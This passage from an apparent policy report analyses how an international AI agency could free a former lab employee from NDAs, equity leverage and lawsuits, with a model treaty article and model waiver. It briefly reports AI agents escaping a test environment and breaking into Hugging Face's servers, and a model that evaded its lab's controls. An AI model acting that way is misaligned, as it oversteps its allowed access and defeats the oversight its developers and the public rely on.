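The agency also needs its own rule on shares. IAEA staff need the Director General's approval to accept a favour or remuneration from outside. That rule might cover a lab's offer to vest equity early, but probably not an ordinary sale of vested units. Some intergovernmental bodies have much looser rules. Under the staff rules of ICCAT, which manages Atlantic tuna fisheries, owning a company's stock does not count as a financial interest in it. An AI agency that copied this rule could let Dwyer test her old lab's models while she still owned $2 million of its equity.

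Whether the agency could adopt such rules depends on who controls it. The IAEA's board decides most matters by simple majority, so one government could not block a waiver requirement. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full text of the draft that MIRI summarises, proposes an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China, either of which could veto a decision of the technical body. The United States could therefore block a requirement that American labs disliked.

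Even a unanimous board could only refuse to appoint Dwyer, and the lab could ignore that as easily as a national agency's refusal.

### Immunity from lawsuits

An international official has a stronger defence in court than an American federal employee, whose statutory protection may not cover contract claims. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962) makes officials "immune from legal process" for what they say, write or do in their official capacity. If Dwyer had the same protection, courts in the participating states would have to dismiss a claim over her published evaluation, whether the lab sued for defamation or breach of contract, and refuse an injunction.

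The lab would probably cite the IAEA's staff regulations, under which immunity does not excuse staff from their "private obligations", and a promise to a former employer is one. But the regulation is an internal rule and cannot take away an immunity that states have granted by treaty. It applies more naturally to unpaid rent and private debts than to publishing the agency's findings, which is official work even if a private contract forbids it.

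Dwyer's earlier agreement to arbitrate should not defeat the immunity either. States grant the immunity for the agency's benefit, so she could not waive it. Only the agency can, and it must do so if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. Letting a company punish an evaluator for an evaluation would harm those interests. The agency must, however, provide another way to settle disputes in which an official has immunity, so a lab with a real grievance, such as the publication of a trade secret, could still pursue it.

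The IAEA agreement expressly continues the immunity of visiting experts and state representatives after their work ends, but it has no such provision for ordinary officials. A new agency should close this gap, because a lab might otherwise wait until Dwyer left the agency and then sue her over an old report. The agreement also leaves most officials unprotected when they speak privately. The Director General and the deputies have the broader immunity of diplomats, which would generally cover private remarks.

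American law matters most to Dwyer because her equity is in the United States. A federal statute, published on GovInfo, gives employees of international organisations immunity for official acts unless the organisation lifts it. Under a related section, also on GovInfo, the president must first designate the organisation and can later withhold or withdraw the protection by executive order. A lab in favour at the White House could ask the president to do so.

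### Why immunity does not protect the equity

Immunity protects an international official from legal process, but the lab could cancel Dwyer's units or leave her out of a tender offer without starting legal proceedings. To challenge either, she would have to bring a claim herself, and the lab could defend itself by proving that she broke the agreement.

Bringing a claim could also weaken Dwyer's position. Diplomats who start a lawsuit lose their immunity against directly related counterclaims, and an arbitrator might apply the same principle to her. If so, a claim to recover her $2 million could expose her to a counterclaim for damages over the report.

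Having the agency hold the equity would not solve the problem. The IAEA agreement protects property in the agency's custody from confiscation by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action, but only when the agency holds it to carry out its own functions. A company that cancels equity under its own rules is not taking any of these kinds of action. Dwyer would probably also need the lab's consent to transfer the equity.

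### Collecting an arbitration award abroad

Suppose an arbitrator in San Francisco decides that the agency's immunity is a question for the courts and orders Dwyer to pay $500,000. To collect from her savings in Vienna, the lab would apply to an Austrian court under the New York Convention of 1958, in which more than 170 states have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The convention favours the lab. According to a guide for judges by the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA), a court can refuse enforcement only on the grounds the convention lists, and the person resisting has to prove them.

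Article V(2)(b) of the New York Convention lets a court refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its own country's public policy. The International Bar Association's *Report on the Public Policy Exception in the New York Convention* (2015) examines this exception country by country. The court may raise it even if Dwyer does not, as UNCTAD's *Recognition and Enforcement of Arbitral Awards* explains. Courts usually read the exception narrowly, but Dwyer would have an unusually good case because Austria would have promised by treaty to protect the agency's staff from legal process. Forcing her to pay because of an official report would break that promise.

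Dwyer could not count on the same result elsewhere. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Public policy as a bar to enforcement* warns that countries' differing approaches to public policy make enforcement uncertain. If a court in Vienna refused to enforce the award, its decision would not bind a court in London or Singapore. States may also limit the convention to commercial disputes, according to a guide by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2016), and some that do so might exclude an employment award. Austria has not made that reservation, so Dwyer could not rely on it there.

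The exception does not help her if her money is in the United States, because an American court would apply domestic arbitration law and the national doctrine of public policy to an award made in San Francisco. If the arbitrator only confirmed that the lab could cancel her units, the lab would not need a foreign court.

### What published proposals cover

None of the main published proposals for an international AI agency appears to address promises the agency's staff have made to AI companies, or equity they hold in them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that Maas and Villalobos catalogued seven institutional models in 2023, and that Robinson proposed in 2025 that the United States and China negotiate an initial agency by 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an AI counterpart to the IAEA and calls a 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues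 the most similar proposal. The literature has concentrated on what such a body would inspect and whether states would comply.

Some proposals do protect whistleblowers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* includes such protections alongside a limit on the computing power used to develop AI. *Article X* comes closest to Dwyer's problem. This draft treaty article, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would void NDAs and non-disparagement agreements that limit protected disclosures. It would also require states to prevent retaliation, including lawsuits and "loss of benefits".

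Dwyer could rely on this protection to tell the agency about a hidden data centre at her old lab. It would help her less with her published evaluation, because it covers only people who give evidence to the agency or a member state. The evidence must also concern a treaty violation or a serious risk of human extinction, and a model that helps intruders might involve neither. "Benefits" could include vested equity, but a lab would dispute whether an invitation to a tender offer is a benefit.

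The same article would let the inspected state reject members of a surprise inspection team, so the lab's government could keep Dwyer off the team even if the lab released her from every promise.

### A model treaty article

A treaty can close these gaps if member states agree to change their own laws. The IAEA immunities agreement is a precedent, since a state that accepts it must be able to carry out its terms under domestic law. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass much the same statute that a national agency would need. The treaty would add protection in the other member states' courts and make it harder for one government to exempt its own labs.

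The following draft is this reference's own and does not come from any existing treaty or proposal.

**Freedom of officials to perform their duties**

1. "Official" means anyone who works for the Agency, has accepted an offer to do so, or used to work for it. "Developer" includes any company that manages equity for a developer's staff.
2. No court or arbitrator in a member state may enforce a contract term against an official for words or acts in the performance of official duties, or for showing the contract to the Agency. This rule applies whenever the parties made the contract and whatever law they chose. The rest of the contract stands.
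3. Each member state shall forbid developers that operate or sell in its territory to cancel, buy back or block the sale of an official's equity because of those words or acts. A developer that treats an official worse than other former staff must prove that it had a different reason.
4. Enforcing an arbitration award that conflicts with this article is contrary to the public policy of every member state.
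5. Officials may share a former employer's trade secrets only with colleagues who need them for their work. The Agency may publish such a secret only if public safety requires it, and only after hearing the developer.
6. This article does not override laws that protect state secrets. A member state shall tell the Agency, within 30 days of a request, which subjects those laws prevent an official from discussing.

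The last sentence of paragraph 2 lets Dwyer keep the equity she received under the exit agreement. Paragraph 4 uses the wording of the New York Convention because member states would still have duties under that convention to countries outside the new treaty. They could refuse an award from such a country under an exception that country has already accepted.

### A lab in a state that has not joined

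If Dwyer's old lab, its holding company and its arbitrator were all in a non-member state, the article would protect her savings in Vienna but not her units. The lab could cancel them, and its home courts might uphold the cancellation. Member states could respond only through paragraph 3, by penalising a local subsidiary or restricting the lab's sales.

The threat of losing access to several large markets should work against a lab that sells its models worldwide, since punishing one former employee is hardly worth that loss. It would do little against a lab that serves only its home market. A lab's home government might also object to foreign interference in its company law, although the EU already applies the AI Act to foreign companies that sell models in the EU.

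*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stronger sanction, denying non-members the AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to unsupervised superintelligence. But states would be unlikely to cut off a country's chips over one official's shares. If the United States stayed outside the treaty, an agency could not protect the equity of many of the recruits it most wanted.

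### A recruit bound by a government secrecy law

Suppose Dwyer worked on a classified defence project before she joined the lab. The government imposes her duty to protect that information and backs it with criminal law, so the lab cannot waive it. Paragraph 6 leaves the duty in place because few governments with military secrets would sign a treaty that removed it. The IAEA's immunity has no express exception for state secrets, but states may make reservations when they accept the agreement, so a government could reserve the right to prosecute its own nationals.

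The 30-day answer would let the agency plan around the restriction. If the American government replied that Dwyer could not discuss one military model, a colleague could evaluate it. But the government might bar her from discussing computer intrusions at all, which would rule out the finding she most needs to publish. A lab with defence contracts could encourage such an answer. The agency could protest that the government was trying to influence its staff, which the IAEA Statute forbids, but it would struggle to prove this without seeing the secrets. The agency would probably have to give her different work or hire someone else.

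## Writing the waiver, and what to do if it is refused or falls short

If Karen Dwyer's old lab agrees to release her from its terms, its lawyers will probably offer a short letter, which may leave as many gaps as OpenAI's 2024 emails. The agency should therefore bring its own draft. OpenAI's old documents are a good test of the draft, because they are public and anyone can check whether it would have covered everything in them.

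### What the lab should sign

Several companies may have to sign the waiver. Under OpenAI's 2024 exit papers, the employee's agreement was with OpenAI OpCo, but the units were in Aestas Management Company. The agreement of a third company, Aestas, set the rules for cancelling units, and a fourth, OpenAI GP, decided who could sell in a tender offer. A waiver from the employer alone would have left the other three free to use their powers. The ban on disparagement also protected officers and investors, and one of them might try to enforce it independently. A lab can't waive an outside investor's rights, but it can promise to pay whatever such a claim costs the former employee.

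The waiver should list every agreement Dwyer has found and then add "every other agreement", in case she has missed one. OpenAI's release left the confidentiality agreement from an employee's first day in "full force and effect", so waiving the release would not have waived that agreement. The release also penalised breaches of "non-competition" obligations, although it contained none itself. The agency should ask the lab to waive terms rather than cancel the whole document. A signer's right to keep vested units depended on the release remaining in effect, so cancelling it could have cost the signer the equity.

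Both the company and the former employee should sign the waiver, because OpenAI's release could be amended only if both sides signed. The release also barred former staff from using or disclosing confidential information without the chief operating officer's written consent, so an email from human resources might not have allowed someone to describe a training method to an agency. In England, a promise given for nothing in return is generally binding only if it is made as a deed, so a former Google DeepMind researcher in London should ask the company for a deed.

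The waiver should also use plain language. Courts often interpret ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, but people who signed OpenAI's release agreed that it would not be read strictly against either side. A waiver can restore that advantage by stating that any ambiguity will be resolved in the official's favour.

The waiver has to let the official both criticise the lab and disclose the terms of the old agreement, since an official who may criticise the lab but not mention the agreement cannot explain her position to anyone. The waiver should also cover mutual non-disparagement promises, which OpenAI's 2024 offer left out, according to the statement Quartz quoted. A lab may want to be free to criticise Dwyer in return, and she can safely agree, because the public loses nothing if it does.

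Just promising to let Dwyer "take part" in equity sales is too weak, because OpenAI's former staff once took part on the worse terms that CNBC described. The waiver should therefore fix the timing, price and limit of her sales. It should also protect money she has already received. If OpenAI's holding company removed a member for cause, or because it judged their membership harmful, it could backdate the cancellation of their units to the conduct that prompted the removal. The member then had to return any distributions (payments from the company) received since that date.

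The waiver has to be permanent because Dwyer may leave the agency and the lab may change owners. OpenAI's release passed the company's rights to its successors, so a buyer of the company could have enforced the release. Even selling the units did not free the seller from the holding-company agreement unless the company consented.

Permission to publish the waiver also matters, because it lets observers check whether a contract explains the regulator's silence about a model.

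### What the lab should keep

Dwyer should keep protecting the lab's trade secrets, with an exception that lets her use what she knows in the agency's work and share it with colleagues who need it. The agency would then owe the lab a duty to keep that information confidential. Without the exception, she would have to act as if she didn't know which tests are likely to find a weakness.

Publication is harder. METR, the testing organisation, let four companies approve which of their non-public evidence could appear in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, but gave them no editorial control over the report. That is sensible for a private body that depends on consent. A public agency should hear the lab's views but make the final decision itself, because a company with a right of approval can withhold an embarrassing incident by calling it sensitive.

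### Model wording

The wording below is original to this report. No lab or agency has adopted it, and a lawyer would have to tailor it to the law that governs the contracts.

**Waiver in favour of a public official**

1. [Employer], [parent company], [equity company] and [manager of the equity company] each give this waiver to [name] ("the Official") and [agency] ("the Agency"). It binds them and anyone who takes over their business or rights. If one of their officers, affiliates or investors brings a claim that this waiver would bar the companies from bringing, the companies will pay the Official's costs and any award.
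2. The waiver applies to the agreements in the attached schedule and to every other agreement or policy that binds the Official to any of the companies. Where an agreement requires a signed amendment or written consent, this document is that amendment or consent.
3. The companies give up every right to restrict or penalise the Official's criticism of them or of anyone connected with them, and every claim that the Official's public duties have harmed their business. This applies even if a company made a similar promise in return. The companies keep their ordinary right to sue for defamation over a false statement.
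4. The Official may reveal the existence and terms of any agreement, and need not tell the companies about a request or order from a public body. The Official and the Agency may publish this waiver.
5. The Official must still protect trade secrets, and other information whose release would endanger security or personal privacy. The Official may nevertheless use any information in the Agency's work and share it with Agency staff and lawyers who need it. The Agency will keep it confidential, and will hear the companies before deciding whether to publish any of it.
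6. No company will cancel, take back or buy out the Official's vested equity, or reclaim money paid for it, because of anything this waiver permits. The Official may sell in every tender offer at the same time and price as current employees, and up to the same limit. A company that treats the Official differently must give written reasons within ten days and prove that they have nothing to do with the Official's speech or work.
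7. This waiver is permanent. It continues after the Official leaves the Agency or sells the equity. All other terms stand, including the Official's right to keep vested equity.
8. The Official and the Agency may each enforce this waiver in court, despite any arbitration clause. Any doubt about its meaning counts in the Official's favour.

A lab will probably resist paragraph 3 most, because it would also let Dwyer write a hostile memoir. The agency can accept a version limited to official duties, but Dwyer would then have to judge, each time a reporter called, whether her answer was official. The agency has more room to bargain over paragraph 5, because Dwyer could still do most of her job if the whole NDA stayed in force outside the agency. OpenAI's 2024 policy on share sales would fall slightly short of paragraph 6, because it puts current staff first when there are too few buyers.

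Dwyer's schedule would list the NDA from her first day, her equity grants, the holding company's rules and the exit agreement. With the waiver signed, she could publish her finding that the model helps with computer intrusions, and explain it to reporters. She could choose a test based on a flaw she remembered in the lab's training methods. She could also tell colleagues about the unpublished incident in which an earlier model evaded the lab's controls, and they could ask the lab for its records before deciding what to release. If the lab invited current staff to sell equity in March but didn't invite Dwyer until June, it would have to explain the delay to her within ten days.

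She would still need to sell her equity to end the conflict of interest.

### What a waiver cannot reach

In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes of METR ranked what she considered the biggest forces against safety-related criticism of labs: confidentiality agreements, then labs' informal powers, then researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than advocates. She did not list non-disparagement clauses. Barnes was describing her own experience at OpenAI and then at an organisation that needs labs' cooperation, so the order may differ for an official with legal powers. But if she is even roughly right, even a perfect waiver of the ban on criticism would remove only one of the smaller obstacles.

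The model wording covers confidentiality only inside the agency. Barnes also supported an idea she credited to "Paul", under which labs would mark certain public statements and let employees publicly attach anonymous caveats or contradictions. She thought it would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability until a safeguard was in place. An agency could host the system itself. It would help Dwyer's team learn that a promise was hollow without relying on her memory, although a lab might guess who wrote a very specific caveat.

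Informal power is harder to limit, because a lab can use it without breaking any promise. Barnes's milder examples were a lab being "a bit less excited to collaborate on research" or enforcing its confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic. The more serious ones were dismissing the critic's colleagues or lying to staff about the critic's conduct. Another participant feared that OpenAI would find a way to cost a critic money even if the criticism did not break the agreement, and pointed to Sam Altman's apparent attempt to remove Helen Toner from its board over a critical policy paper.

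An agency is most exposed to this pressure when it depends on voluntary access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November 2026, and stresses that nobody was forcing it to. He argues that the access falls short of Altman's earlier pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. A company that sets the terms of access can narrow them after a harsh report. Dwyer might soften a finding to protect her colleagues' access to the next model, even if she had nothing to fear for herself.

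The wish to appear neutral is mostly a virtue in a regulator, but it causes trouble when an evaluator describes very different results in the same mild language to avoid seeming to favour one company. Former lab staff may feel this pressure more than others, because critics will suspect them of loyalty if they are kind to their old employer and of a grudge if they are harsh.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

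Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. In July, the company had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, with Korbak as its technical contact, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

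Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no further details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that their joint letter maintains he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

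OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect.

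Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak may have been doing his job and still have sent METR something a policy forbade. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the information. Wang's account suggests that contact with METR does not explain all three dismissals.

The case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats former staff. OpenAI used its power to dismiss people, which no lab has over Dwyer. Leaving also did not silence the three, who criticised the company publicly within about a week of the first reports.

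It matters more for the people Dwyer would want to question. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. If that is right, a former teammate might be afraid to answer Dwyer's questions about a strange test result even if a waiver freed her to ask them. The teammate would at least be safer talking to her than to METR. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explained that California's whistleblower protections against dismissal cover disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties.

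An official who hopes to return to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even with no equity or contract, and no waiver can remove that reason. Wang, for example, interned at OpenAI in 2019, later led a team at the British institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025, though nothing suggests that the prospect of returning affected her government work. An agency can ask officials to report any job talks and take them off work involving the company while the talks last.

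### If the lab refuses or signs only part

A partial waiver leaves particular gaps, and the agency can deal with each of them separately.

| What the lab leaves out | What Dwyer still cannot safely do | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of terms | Explain publicly what she promised | Announce that it asked for a waiver and did not receive a full one |
| Use of confidential information | Design tests from what she remembers | Have colleagues choose the tests and record their reasons |
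| Equity | Publish criticism without risking her holding | Keep her off the lab's evaluations until she sells |
| Unofficial speech | Answer a reporter's casual question | Send such questions to its press office |
| Permanence | Rely on the waiver after the lab changes its mind | Treat it as a refusal for any work that will last years |

If the lab refuses outright, the agency has to decide how much of Dwyer's expertise it can still use. Few people have trained the largest models, and most of them have worked for one of a handful of companies. If the agency rejected everyone whose former lab won't sign a waiver, its evaluators would know less than the lab staff whose work they check.

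**Disclosing the tie** lets the agency keep all of her expertise. A notice on each report could name her former employer and state that it declined to release her from the agreement. Readers can then discount what she writes, although they won't know by how much, and her incentives stay the same. The secrecy clause may also stop her from supplying the details. One critic in the canaries discussion wanted officials who intended to ignore their agreements to say so publicly. That might reassure readers, but it would also give the lab a written statement that any breach was deliberate.

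**A second signatory** is a colleague with no tie to the lab who examines the raw results and must agree to the published conclusion. This works well for Dwyer's finding about computer intrusions, because someone else can repeat the test, but less well for deciding what to test, because a reviewer may not notice what was left out. The agency also needs a second expert, and one who came from a competitor may have a financial interest in a result that is bad for the lab.

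**Other duties** would keep Dwyer away from her old lab's models but let her evaluate other labs' models. The agency would lose less than it might seem, because without a waiver she could not lawfully use much of her inside knowledge anyway. If the agency oversees four labs of similar size, she can still work on about three quarters of the evaluations, and she can design general tests for colleagues to run on her old lab's models. The arrangement begins to fail when several recruits come from the same lab, because that lab would then have the fewest qualified people examining it and would benefit from having refused the waivers.

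**A promise to pay legal costs** deals with the fear of a lawsuit, though it would not replace cancelled equity. One participant in the canaries discussion pointed out that even a person who would probably win faces large risk and expense. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the lab brings a claim and, if it does, a 25% chance that it wins. Each side spends $400,000 on lawyers, and the damages are $500,000. OpenAI's release made the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so under similar terms Dwyer would owe nothing if she won and $1.3 million if she lost, leaving aside the arbitrator's charges. Her expected cost is $16,250, about 9% of a $180,000 salary. An agency can carry that risk far more easily than she can. But American agencies generally may not promise unlimited payments that Congress has not funded, so the promise would need a cap or special authority.

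**Not appointing her** is justified if most of her work would concern her old lab, or if she would run a small agency that could not make decisions without her. It is the only option that removes the tie completely, but it lets the lab decide who regulates it.

For Dwyer, the agency should probably combine several of these measures. It could appoint her as head of testing, disclose the refusal, promise to defend her, and give her deputy full authority over evaluations of her old lab. It should ask the lab again every year, since a new general counsel or an approaching share listing may change the answer. If the agency tested only that lab, it would do better to hire someone else.

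### Signs that a tie is still influencing decisions

Unlike outsiders, the agency can see the drafts of an evaluation. It should keep every version, record who changed each finding and why, and compare how an official edits reports on their former employer with how that official edits other reports.

Suppose Dwyer reviews 40 draft findings, ten from each of four labs, and softens six of the ten about her old lab and four of the other 30. If she treated all the labs alike, a difference at least that large in her old lab's favour would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If she softened only three of the ten, and still four of the other 30, the chance would be about 23%, which is too high to be good evidence of bias. A mild bias could therefore go unnoticed for years. Even the larger difference may not be due to bias, because Dwyer knows the lab well enough to spot colleagues' mistakes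 about it.

The agency can check by removing company names from some results and asking Dwyer and a colleague to grade them separately. If her grades match the colleague's when the names are hidden but are milder when she can see the names, her expertise does not explain the difference. She may recognise her old lab's model by its writing style, so the test works best with scores and short summaries.

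Other signs appear outside the text. Dwyer might repeatedly schedule the old lab's reports for after a tender offer, leave out a test she requires of its competitors, or discuss wording with former colleagues by private message. She might ask for legal advice before criticising that lab but no other. Unusual harshness deserves the same attention, since she may be trying to prove her independence. The lab's conduct can also be a sign, for instance if it answers the agency's questions more slowly after a critical report or leaves her out of a share sale.

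None of this proves misconduct, and an accusation would lead other officials to hide their difficulties. A manager who notices a pattern should ask Dwyer whether the lab has contacted her and whether any promise or payment is worrying her. Meanwhile, a colleague should take over the file and recheck the softened findings against the original data.
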